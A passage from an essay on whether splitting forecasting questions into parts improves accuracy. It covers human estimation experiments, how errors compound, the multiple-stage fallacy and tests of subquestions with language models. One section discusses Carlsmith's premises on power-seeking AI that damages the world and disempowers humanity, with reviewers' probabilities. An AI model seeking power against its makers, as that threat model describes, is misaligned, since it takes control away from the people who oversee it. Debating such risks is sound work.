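| Postcards in a radio contest | 66.5 million | not asked | 831.3 / 147.8 | 351.0 / 184.7 |

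Decomposed estimates did worse in only one of the 13 comparisons and significantly better in nine. Decomposition also prevented many very large errors. On the tobacco question, 64% of direct estimates were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of decomposed ones.

The gains were largest where the students knew least, but the improved estimates could still be useless. Even with the parts laid out, the typical estimate for the postcards was off by a factor of more than 140. People have little feel for numbers of this size. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) admit in *Judgmental Decomposition* that the paper originally gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion by mistake, and that other papers repeated the figure without anyone questioning it.

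The students who decomposed the problems received ready-made parts. Two of the researchers and another professor had written these without knowing the true answers, trying to choose parts that people would know something about. In a small side test, 11 students who split up two problems on their own did worse on both than 11 who received the parts, although the difference could be due to chance. A pipeline that writes its own subquestions is in the same position as the students who split up the problems themselves.

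### When it makes estimates worse

MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that decomposition helps only when the answer is a very large number that people are unsure about. They first sorted 15 problems from the 1975 experiment and a similar one from 1988. On nine problems with large and uncertain answers, decomposition reduced the typical error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0 in the 1988 study and from 18.0 to 5.7 in the 1975 one. On five problems with more familiar quantities, such as the number of physicians, decomposition raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3. The number of high school dropouts was the only smaller quantity for which it helped.

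They then ran a new experiment on ten problems, in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates.

| Quantity | True value | Direct error ratio | Decomposed error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
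| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition improved estimates for five of the six large quantities and worsened them for three of the four small ones. The gains for shoes and trousers were small enough to be due to chance, so the clear successes are the area, the accidents and the wheat.

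MacGregor and Armstrong describe the result for large quantities as roughly a 20-fold improvement, but they got that number by subtracting one error ratio from the other. For wheat, they count 45.7 − 6.9 = 38.8 as the reduction, though the error became only 6.6 times smaller. Dividing the ratios instead gives an average improvement of a little under fivefold for the six large quantities. For the small ones, the error roughly doubled, where the paper reports an increase of 458%. (The 1.9 for car accidents also looks too good. The quartiles that MacGregor and Armstrong report for the same estimates imply at least 2.7.)

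The line between large and small numbers is somewhat arbitrary. MacGregor and Armstrong first defined extreme numbers as those with more than seven digits, then changed this to seven or more after looking at the older data. The area of the US, one of the three clear successes, has exactly seven digits. The number of digits also depends on the unit, since the distance from New York to San Francisco is a much bigger number in inches than in miles. The important factor is probably whether people have any feel for the number they have to produce.

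### How errors combine in a product

If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If one part is 20% too high and the other is too low by the same factor, the errors cancel. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. Let dᵢ be the logarithm of the estimate of part i divided by its true value. For k parts,

ln(estimate of the whole / true value) = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ.

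Suppose every dᵢ has the same average b, which is the bias, and varies around it with standard deviation s, independently of the others. The mean squared error of the whole, on the logarithmic scale, is then

k²b² + ks².

Multiplying five estimates together makes a bias they share five times as large on a log scale, but random errors partly cancel, so they grow only by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. If all five estimates are 20% too high, the product is about 2.5 times the true value. If each is instead off by the same factor in a random direction, the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.5.

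Even when the parts' errors partly cancel, the whole typically has a larger error than any one part. Decomposition therefore improves an estimate only if people can estimate the parts much more accurately than the whole. If direct estimates are typically off by a factor of 10, then with five parts and independent errors, each part has to be within a factor of about 2.8. If all five errors go the same way, that limit falls to about 1.6.

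The wheat question met this condition. The middle half of the direct estimates ran from 15 million to 30 billion bushels, a 2,000-fold range. People found the parts easier to estimate, and the middle half of the decomposed estimates ran from about 4.5 billion to 35 billion, less than an eightfold range. But the true value was 4.2 billion, so at least three quarters of the decomposed estimates were too high. Averaging more people's answers would not have removed this shared upward bias.

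Decomposition made estimates of Argentine immigration worse. The middle half of the direct estimates ran from 2,000 to 20,000 people a year, which was reasonable given the true value of 2,800. The decomposed estimates ran from 4,000 to 550,000. Estimates of each part varied by as large a factor as direct estimates of the whole, so splitting the problem replaced one hard question with several equally hard ones. MacGregor and Armstrong add that the errors in the parts weren't independent. The typical participant got one part, the US population, wrong by a factor of almost two, but that explains only a little of the added error.

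Decomposition can also help by removing a bias from the direct estimates. For car accidents, the middle half of the direct estimates ran from 100,000 to 1.5 million, all far below the true 24.1 million. The decomposed estimates varied more, from 1.2 million to 63 million, but they were much closer to the truth. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend running a small trial and keeping the direct method if its estimates agree more closely, but that rule would have rejected decomposition on this problem, where it helped most.

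When premise accuracy is held fixed, shared errors make the grant pipeline's conclusion more likely to be correct. But they make a product of quantities less accurate, because each further error in the same direction moves the result further from the true value.

A forecaster can sometimes avoid the problem by looking up a part. In *Divide and Conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) gave participants the US population instead of asking them to guess it. The participants also reported that the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. It is worth checking whether this is true of a given question before relying on a split.

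### Splitting a probability into cases

In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) derive the random error of a decomposed probability estimate from the characteristics of its component assessments. They express the effect of decomposition as the percentage change in error compared with a direct assessment.

A probability can be broken into parts by conditioning it on a related event. To estimate the chance that a firm wins a contract, someone can judge the chance of a rival bidding and the firm's chances of winning with and without that bid, then combine them using the law of total probability. Suppose the true judgments are a 50% chance of a rival, a 40% chance of winning against one and an 80% chance otherwise. The overall chance of winning is then 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%. If each of the three assessments has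 an independent random error of 10 percentage points, the result has an error of about 8 points, which is more precise than a direct assessment with a 10-point error. But if the person's mood shifts both chances of winning equally in the same direction, the error rises to about 11 points.

This advantage comes from averaging the two cases, which reduces only random error. If someone always overrates the firm by 10 points, the estimates for both cases will be 10 points too high, and so will their weighted average.

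Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities*, tested the method on graduate business students with 32 general knowledge questions. They gave the questionnaire more than once to measure how much each person's answers changed, and scored accuracy with a quadratic rule, the family that includes the Brier score. The conditioned assessments were more stable and more accurate than the direct ones. Kleinmuntz and colleagues explain that combining people's conditional probabilities reduces random error.

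Splitting a forecast into more scenarios doesn't always improve it, since ten scenarios may be harder to judge than two. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) notes that earlier analyses assumed each assessment stays equally precise however many scenarios the forecaster adds. The paper lets precision change with the number of scenarios, and finds that decomposition never helps in some situations, always helps in others, and in others helps only near the best number of scenarios.

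### Confidence in decomposed estimates

MacGregor and Armstrong also tested calibration, by asking participants for the probability that each estimate was within 10% of the true value.

| Method | Mean stated probability | Share within 10% | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38.9% | 10.9% | 28.0 points |
| Decomposed | 32.6% | 9.0% | 23.6 points |

Decomposition reduced overconfidence by about 4 points, but most of it remained. The improvement came entirely from lower confidence, because slightly fewer of the decomposed estimates were within 10% of the true value. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that working through the parts made people notice how hard the problem was. This can lower confidence too much, as it did for the number of US presidents, where the stated probability fell from 64% to 35% although decomposed estimates were only slightly worse than direct ones.

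Hora, Dodd and Hora (1993), in *Decomposition in Probability Assessments of Continuous Variables*, studied whole probability distributions, which give the probability of each range of values. They found that distributions built by decomposition were better calibrated than those assessed directly. When distributions are well calibrated, their 90% ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time. MacGregor and Armstrong report that decomposition also gave more accurate estimates in that study for three quantities of at least eight digits, such as the sales of a drugstore chain in Hawaii.

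Whether the range for a combined estimate is wide enough depends partly on whether the parts' errors are assumed to be independent, and the person who estimates the parts may never see that assumption. Suppose someone is 90% sure of each of two parts to within a factor of 2. If the errors are independent and roughly normal on the logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the product extends to a factor of about 2.7 either way. If both errors come from the same misconception, it extends to a factor of 4. Assuming independence in that case would give a range that is much too narrow, even though both inputs were calibrated.

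### Better structure or more thought?

People usually think for longer when they answer six subquestions than when they answer one question. A reader commenting on *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a post that reviews this research, argues that the extra thinking time could therefore explain any benefit found for decomposition. The experiments are open to this objection. MacGregor and Armstrong gave the decomposition group half as many problems as the direct group because there wasn't time for more.

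The 1975 experiment allows a rough check on whether part of the benefit of decomposition comes from extra thought. Armstrong and colleagues told Group 1 that the task would take less than 15 minutes, but told Group 3 to use the full 15. Decomposition made the typical error on the tobacco question almost 50 times smaller in Group 1 but only 1.6 times smaller in Group 3, mainly because Group 3's direct estimates were much better. This is what one would expect if extra thought accounted for part of the benefit.

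But the groups also differed in the wording, order and number of questions, so time may not be the reason. Decomposition still helped Group 3 with four of the five questions. And the direct group may not have used its time well, since few of those students wrote down any calculations. A better test would have the direct group spend the same time on each question and write out its reasoning.

Another reader of the same post suggests that subquestions chosen by someone else may not match how a forecaster would naturally approach the problem, and may take time away from better ones the forecaster would have come up with alone.

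### Little evidence on yes-or-no events

Most of this evidence is about quantities, and much of the rest is about time series, such as monthly sales. Few studies have tested multiplying the probabilities of several yes-or-no statements, as the grant pipeline does. The conditioning experiments are about probabilities, but they average over cases, so they don't test this kind of multiplication.

*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a later version of the post, relies on a 2006 review of judgmental forecasting by Lawrence and colleagues. The review found surprisingly little research on decomposition from the previous 25 years, and only a few studies that compared decomposed forecasts with those of a control group. In one, people forecast a time series more accurately when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random component separately. In another, separate estimates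 helped when several special events disturbed a series at once. Lawrence and colleagues write that many other proposals for decomposition rested on "an act of faith" or on the fact that it leaves a record others can check.

They also repeat Goodwin and Wright's 1993 warnings that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the extra judgments tire people out, or if the parts are more complex or less familiar than the whole. For example, a sales manager may have a good sense of next month's sales but no idea of the market's total size.

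Later work on time series is more favourable to decomposition. Tessier and Armstrong (2015) split a forecast into the current level of a series and its future change. They cite earlier research in which decomposition reduced forecasting errors by 35% in general, and by 23% for this split. The parts of such a forecast are added together, so an error in one doesn't magnify an error in another.

In a newer trial, reported in *Fermi problems as tools for understanding number generation and Benford's law*, Burns (2023) gave people the same questions about quantities with and without subquestions, and the subquestions didn't make their estimates more accurate. Fermi problems are questions that people answer by multiplying rough guesses. Burns presents this as the first empirical test of such problems, though the Polaroid question is also a Fermi problem. He regards the trial as a first attempt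 that shows how to test the idea more rigorously.

*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* proposes an experiment on yes-or-no events. Four forecasters would spend 20 minutes on each question, using either a product of probabilities or another method, chosen at random. Together they could make 70 forecasts in under six hours. Equal time would answer the objection about extra thought, but 70 forecasts are probably too few. If the Brier scores of single forecasts have a standard deviation of about 0.25, the average scores of two sets of 35 will typically differ by about 0.06 by chance, which is as large as many real differences between forecasting methods.

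## Does multiplying the probabilities of stages make forecasts too low?

In August 2015, Donald Trump led the race for the Republican presidential nomination. In "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an article on his news site FiveThirtyEight, the statistician Nate Silver argued that Trump would still probably lose because he had to survive six stages. The reference site Arbital's entry *Multiple stage fallacy* lists them as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and multiplying these gives at most 1.6%. On a podcast that month he put the chance at 2%, according to Gizmodo. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", as Business Insider reported.

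One surprise doesn't prove much, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. The forecast for the later stages is stronger evidence. By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages, and Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets put his chances at about 75%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the risks of AI, uses this case in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* to describe a mistake he thinks is common. Someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, multiplies their estimated probabilities, and gets a number that is far too low. Yudkowsky attributes this to three errors: forecasters don't adjust the later stages for success in the earlier ones, they avoid probabilities close to 100%, and they forget that the outcome can happen without every stage.

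### What four successes say about the fifth

Suppose that in August 2015 there was a 10% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 95% chance of passing each stage. Otherwise he was a weak one, with a 45% chance of passing each. As of August, his chance of passing any single stage was then 50%, as in Silver's article. But each stage he passed would make it more likely that he was a strong candidate.

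| Stage | Judged by itself in August | Given success in all earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% |
| 3 | 50% | 62% |
| 4 | 50% | 71% |
| 5 | 50% | 79% |
| 6 | 50% | 86% |
| Product | 1.6% | 8.1% |

After four successes, the chance of passing the last two stages is 0.79 × 0.86, or 68%, close to the markets' estimate. The numbers are invented, but they show that 8% in August and 68% in March can come from the same view of the race. Yudkowsky grants that a low forecast in August might not have been crazy.

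Silver certainly knew that the chain rule needs conditional probabilities. Yudkowsky guesses that people who know this still don't adjust enough, because imagining that Trump has won four stages changes their minds less than seeing him do it. Evidence of Trump's strength was also arriving well before the voting. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* argues that he became recognizable as a serious contender sometime between July 2015 and January 2016, by which time he had lasted long enough for the Republican nomination rules to work in his favour.

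### Probabilities that stay near the middle

Even a forecaster who correctly conditions each stage's probability on the earlier stages can get a product that is much too low by being a little too cautious at each stage. For example, if every stage has a 95% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, a forecaster who moves each estimate a third of the way towards 50% will multiply figures of 80% instead of 95%.

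| Number of stages | Product at 95% each | Product at 80% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 3 | 86% | 51% |
| 6 | 74% | 26% |
| 12 | 54% | 7% |

With one stage, the caution costs 15 percentage points. With six, it turns a likely outcome into an unlikely one.

Yudkowsky thinks that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this. In March 2016, the market price implied roughly an 80% chance that Trump would get enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then win at the convention. Without the market, anyone giving those figures would have sounded overconfident.

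Forecasters also have some choice in how many stages to list, and a sceptic can always add more. This makes no difference if the forecaster is consistent, because smaller stages get higher probabilities. An outcome with a 74% chance needs about 95% per stage when it has six stages and 97.5% when it has twelve. But a forecaster who won't give any stage more than 80% can make the same outcome look as improbable as they want by adding stages.

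Hedging can also raise the product. If six stages each have a true probability of 20%, moving each estimate a third of the way towards 50% raises it to 30%, and the product becomes about eleven times too large. The fallacy in Yudkowsky's sense therefore requires stages that are more likely than not.

### Stages that turn out to be optional

Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the expected sixth stage, a fight at the convention, never happened. Dropping the sixth stage doubles Silver's estimate from 1.6% to only 3.1%, so it explains little of the error. The size of the correction depends on how likely the other routes to the outcome are, as it does when a conclusion survives a false premise.

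When an outcome can happen in any of several ways, hedging the probability of each one upward makes the forecast too high rather than too low. Suppose the manufacturer from the grant example could apply to six other schemes, each with an independent 5% chance of success. The chance of getting at least one grant is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. If a cautious adviser raises each 5% to 20% to avoid being too sure, the estimate rises to 74%. An argument that something could happen in many ways therefore deserves as much suspicion as an argument that many things have to go right.

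### Is it a fallacy?

The chain rule is exact, so multiplying can't be the error. If the result is wrong, either the probabilities were wrong or some of the stages weren't necessary. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" obscures this, because it lets people dismiss an argument just because it has stages, without finding a mistake in any of them.

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that a body frozen after death can later be revived in some form. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replies that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had said. For instance, he had estimated the chance that the cryonics company fails given that society hasn't collapsed. He had also thought it unlikely that simulating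 him would be too expensive, because a world that had reached that stage would have cheap and powerful computers. He gave physical revival, another route, less than 0.1%. He had wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up, so he wasn't a motivated sceptic.

Kaufman concedes that it is hard to imagine a string of successes vividly enough, and that his first version had too many categories for "other" problems, which alone added up to a 75% chance of failure.

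Kaufman also defends the method in general. Companies routinely estimate what share of people will make a purchase by multiplying the rates for the steps leading to it, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. He is right, but companies can count how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next, so their rates are already conditional. Forecasters have no such counts for the revival of cryonics patients, so they have to imagine that the earlier stages succeeded and estimate from there. Forecasting tournaments may be a better precedent. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in one, the Good Judgment Project, as saying that the top forecasters used stages all the time. This is only one person's recollection, but Yudkowsky's case rests on two examples, one of which has no known outcome.

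Labelling the estimates as conditional doesn't fully prevent the fallacy either. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog recently estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers didn't intend) will kill or disempower humanity. He multiplied five conditional probabilities: 90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%. He knew about the fallacy, and replied in advance that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying at all. Max Harms, who works on AI alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks he committed the fallacy anyway by falling back on general uncertainty at each step. Harms illustrates the problem by splitting survival over a century into a hundred yearly stages. Someone who knows nothing about the year 2093 might think 99% a cautious estimate of the chance of surviving it, but using 99% for every year gives only a 37% chance of surviving the century (0.99¹⁰⁰).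 Hedging makes disaster look too likely in this example because the stages multiply to give the chance of survival.

### People who judge the whole at once

Estimating the outcome directly avoids multiplying stages, but direct estimates of conjunctions tend to be too high. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between a gamble on a single simple event and a gamble on a series of such events. Their choices suggested that they judged the probability of the series to be closer to that of its components than it really is. They overestimated the probability of events that required every component and underestimated the probability of events that required only one.

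This can mislead someone betting on marbles drawn from a bag, with each marble put back before the next draw. If 90% of the marbles are red, the chance of drawing red seven times in a row is 0.9⁷, or 48%. A coin toss is a better bet, but the 90% makes the marbles look attractive. If only 10% are red, the chance of drawing at least one red in seven draws is 52%, which is slightly better than the coin toss, though it doesn't feel that way.

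Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often rate "A or B" as less likely than one of the two alone, which can't be true. The people in their two studies hadn't misread "or" as "one but not both". They seemed to have averaged the two likelihoods. Averaging would also explain Bar-Hillel's result. If A has a probability of 0.9 and B has a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.7, but "A and B" can't be above 0.5 and "A or B" can't be below 0.9.

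| Outcome | Judged as a whole | Calculated from hedged parts |
|---|---|---|
| Needs every one of several likely stages | too high | too low |
| Needs any one of several unlikely routes | too low | too high |

When a direct estimate is higher than the product of the stage probabilities, errors in both methods may have contributed to the gap. The true probability can lie between the two numbers, and the gap by itself doesn't show how far it is from either.

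### How a list changes the estimate

Writing out the parts can also change people's judgment before anyone multiplies. Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. A tree for a car that won't start might have branches for the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and "all other problems". Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, found that people judged a branch more important when it was split in two. People also hardly noticed when the tree left causes out. Adding detail had only small effects.

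If a fault tree leaves out the battery, the battery's probability should move to "all other problems". Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, confirm that only part of it does. They tested three explanations, including that people can't easily think of causes they aren't shown and that people trust the tree to be complete. Either would matter for the grant pipeline, because an official who reads its five conditions is unlikely to notice that the scheme has a sixth.

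Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a general account. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

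Breaking a description into parts, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, tends to increase its total support. Suppose "the firm qualifies" has a support of 3 and "the firm fails some condition" has a support of 1. The judged chance of qualifying is 3/4, or 75%. If someone lists the five conditions the firm might fail, and each gets a support of 0.4, the support for failure rises to 2 and the judged chance of qualifying falls to 60% without any new information about the firm.

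A list of stages is also a list of ways to fail, so it can make success seem less likely even to a reader who never multiplies. A list of routes to success has the opposite effect. Kaufman's "other" categories look like an example of unpacking, since each one led to a slightly higher estimate of the probability of failure. Tversky and Koehler found the effect weaker when people judge frequencies, so it may help to ask how many of 100 such firms would qualify.

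### Six premises about AI

The best-documented dispute over stages concerns a report by Joe Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance that by 2070 humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems that seek it against their makers' intentions. He splits this into six premises, each conditional on the ones before. Several reviewers gave numbers for the same premises, including Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, who is far more pessimistic. So did a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, whose medians from May 2023 appear in Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

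| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI systems that plan and understand power are feasible | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have lost power for good | 40% | 5% | 95% |
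| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |

Soares objects that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about n premises will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three, and he notes that Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. The table is evidence against the strong form of this objection, because the same six premises produced estimates from 0.2% to 69%, so the format didn't determine the answer. The superforecasters' product is well below 1.6%, mainly because they gave the fifth premise only 5%, far from the 50% the objection predicts. That premise alone accounts for an eightfold difference from Carlsmith's estimate.

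Soares also tested the effect on himself. His numbers multiplied to 77% in a version with three premises and 69% in one with six. He had predicted a drop before he picked the second set of numbers, but the drop is small. Carlsmith's figures barely change (5.1% with six premises and 4.6% with three), though he had tried to make them match.

The superforecasters put the probability that all six premises are true at 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. That gap could arise without the fallacy, because the median of the forecasters' products can differ from the product of their medians. Suppose three forecasters give two premises 90% and 30%, 30% and 90%, and 30% and 30%. The median for each premise is 30%, so the product of the medians is 9%. The forecasters' own products are 27%, 27% and 9%, so their median is 27%, three times as high, even though all three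 forecasters are coherent. The survey also asked each superforecaster whether multiplying gave a different number from a direct estimate, which is a better test because it compares two answers from the same person.

Carlsmith anticipated most of the criticism. He warns that people may treat the premises as less correlated than they are and may avoid very high probabilities. He also calls his 5% a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. He would add only a percentage point or two for this, since nearly any such scenario involves most of the premises. His low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

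In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argues that some claims really are conjunctive. Being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery, requires three separate unlikely events, so it should be split up. Where a common cause links the stages, he suggests making that cause a premise. For Trump, the premise would be that he is a very effective campaigner, as with the strong and weak candidates above. Carlsmith also took seriously that a world with a trillion dollars of damage may already be close to disaster. Raising the fifth premise's probability from 40% to 80% for that reason would double his total.

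Carlsmith and Soares also disagree about which outcome to split into stages. Carlsmith restated his argument as a list of ways humanity could be fine, and got 95%. Soares replies that this is the same calculation in reverse, because such a list pushes the answer towards 63 in 64 for anyone who hedges on each item. He would rather list what survival requires. His example is at least 20 years to prepare (50%), an alignment problem that proves fairly easy (75%), and a competent research culture (60%), which together give a 22.5% chance of survival.

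Carlsmith's premises would together guarantee a catastrophe, so the product of their probabilities is a minimum for the probability of catastrophe, like Plantinga's product. Soares's conditions are supposed to be necessary for survival, so their product is a maximum for the probability of survival, but only if each condition really is necessary. Carlsmith doubts that, because humanity might survive even with less than 20 years to prepare. Asking whether the listed conditions are together sufficient or each necessary seems more useful than arguing about how many there are.

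### Hedged and overconfident pipelines

A pipeline that multiplies the probabilities of its premises can produce a forecast that is too low or too high, depending on how its stated confidence compares with its accuracy. The next table uses six premises.

| Confidence in each premise | Each premise right | Product | Conclusion right if errors are independent | Conclusion right if errors all coincide |
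|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 26% | 74% | 95% |
| 95% | 80% | 74% | 26% | 80% |

The forecast for the hedged pipeline in the first row is too low, as the multiple-stage fallacy predicts, and shared errors widen the gap between the forecast and the actual success rate. The forecast for the overconfident pipeline is too high, unless its errors overlap enough to cancel the excess. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, Qwen was overconfident about maths and trivia questions but too cautious about its single actions in the simulated household. Yudkowsky's warning therefore applies to the household agent, but following it on the maths questions would make the forecasts less accurate.

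A designer can also cause the situation in the first row by accident. Suppose she has read that models are overconfident and caps every stated confidence at 90%. With twenty premises, the pipeline can then never report more than about 12% confidence, even if it is nearly always right.

Pipelines have one advantage over Silver. He had to imagine in August what he would think in March, while a later call can read the earlier subanswers before it states its confidence. But those subanswers may be wrong, and the call has no record of which ones are. The chain rule requires the probability that the call's own subanswer is right if the earlier ones are, and we can request that probability in the prompt.

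Comparing the probability of a whole with those of its parts, as in the coherence tests described earlier, can also reveal hedging. If a model call gives a 90% probability that turnover was below 50 million euros, the designer can ask separately how likely it is that the pipeline has the right accounts and that it read them correctly. If those are the only ways to go wrong, two answers of about 95% would fit the original figure, since they multiply to about 90%. Two answers of 90% would suggest that the model gives 90% whatever the question, and that the combined probability will fall each time the question is split further.

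## Does breaking questions into parts improve forecasts by language models?

The experiments on people provided little evidence about yes-or-no events. Language models are much easier to test on these than people are, because a model can forecast the same event hundreds of times, with and without subquestions. Early models did worse than good human forecasters, as Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) recount in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. Researchers have since tried many ways to improve them, from better prompts to news searches, but only a few have tested subquestions directly.

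### Five hundred forecasts with subquestions

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used questions about events in late 2025, such as whether a British sentencing bill would become law by 31 December. For 500 of them, an agent wrote three to five subquestions meant to be informative about the main question. GPT-5 researched and forecast each subquestion. Gemini 3 Pro then forecast each main question from the original research, the subforecasts and the research behind them, and, for comparison, from the original research alone.

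| | Without subquestions | With subquestions |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Calibration penalty | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Reward for telling cases apart | 0.091 | 0.083 |

The forecasts with subquestions had a Brier score about 6% better than those without. When Bosse and colleagues resampled the questions 10,000 times, the forecasts with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of the samples. They call the improvement significant, but it could still be due to chance.

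Gemini used the subforecasts as evidence instead of multiplying them, and it could discount any that looked badly researched. A little caution at each step therefore didn't have to compound, as it does when probabilities are multiplied. But this method doesn't guarantee that the forecasts will be consistent with each other. If a subforecast gives a 60% chance that the House of Lords passes a bill in time, Gemini could still give a 70% chance that the bill becomes law.

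The whole gain came from better calibration, and the forecasts with subquestions were slightly worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Perfect recalibration would have removed both calibration penalties, leaving scores of about 0.115 without subquestions and 0.124 with them, so a calibrator trained on past outcomes might have helped more than the subquestions did. But the penalty estimates are uncertain. Over the full set of about 1,500 questions, Gemini's penalty without subquestions was only 0.013, half of what it was on these 500. Recalibration can also make forecasts worse. When Yuan and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.1's forecasts, the Brier score worsened by 1.7%.

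Subquestions may have improved calibration by offsetting the models' tendency to lean towards "yes". Their average forecasts on the full set were between 37% and 42%, while only 29% of the events happened. Bosse and colleagues noticed that large institutions almost never carried out an announced plan within three months. Subquestions may have drawn Gemini's attention to the steps that could cause a delay. That would lower its forecasts and improve their calibration even if the subforecasts were poor. This is a guess, though it fits the finding that a list of ways to fail makes success seem less likely.

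### Better structure or more research?

GPT-5 also did extra web research for each subquestion, two days after the original research, when more news was available. Bosse and colleagues were testing whether extra effort improves forecasts on their questions, so they didn't need a control group with the same amount of research and no subquestions. Without one, we can't tell from their result whether the split itself helped. Extra computation alone can produce a gain of this size. Yuan and colleagues improved the Brier score by 6.6% by averaging ten forecasts of the same question.

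There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that splitting a question helps by itself. Suppose the main question is whether a recession will come, and the subquestion is whether investment in AI data centres will shrink. A forecaster gives the shrinkage a 30% chance, and a recession a 50% chance if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. By the law of total probability, the chance of a recession is

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29.

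A coherent forecaster would have said 29% even without the subquestion. Listing an uncertain event adds no information until someone learns more about it. Splitting the question can help if the forecaster's direct estimate was inconsistent with the estimates for the parts and those were more accurate, or if research on the subquestion finds something that research on the main question missed.

### Can models find the right subquestions?

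The recession example comes from Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, who tested whether models can find subquestions worth answering. They took 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and asked eight models for one subquestion each, to be settled within a given 30-day window. They then looked at how far the market's probability for the main question moved around the time the answer came out. If it moved from p to p′, the subquestion scored

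p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

bits. A move from 50% to 60% scores 0.029. The last column of the table converts each average score into a single move from 50%.

| | Average score in bits | Equivalent to a move from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best model | 0.016 | 57% |
| A random moment in the window | 0.007 | 55% |
| The best moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 | 71% |

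Only Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did significantly better than the random-moment baseline. No real forecaster could match the hindsight figure, because many large price moves follow events that nobody could have named in advance.

Small differences in wording greatly affected how subquestions scored. One question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Opus's subquestion was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The market moved sharply when the police arrested two people, so Opus's subquestion scored 0.135. The charges came four days later, after the market had already adjusted to the news, so DeepSeek's scored 0.002.

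Dai and colleagues also told three smaller models how Opus's subquestions had turned out, information that no real forecaster has. The models' average Brier score on the main questions fell from 0.198 to 0.176. So knowing the answer to one well-chosen subquestion can improve a forecast considerably. A pipeline's forecasts should improve less, because it has only a forecast of that answer.

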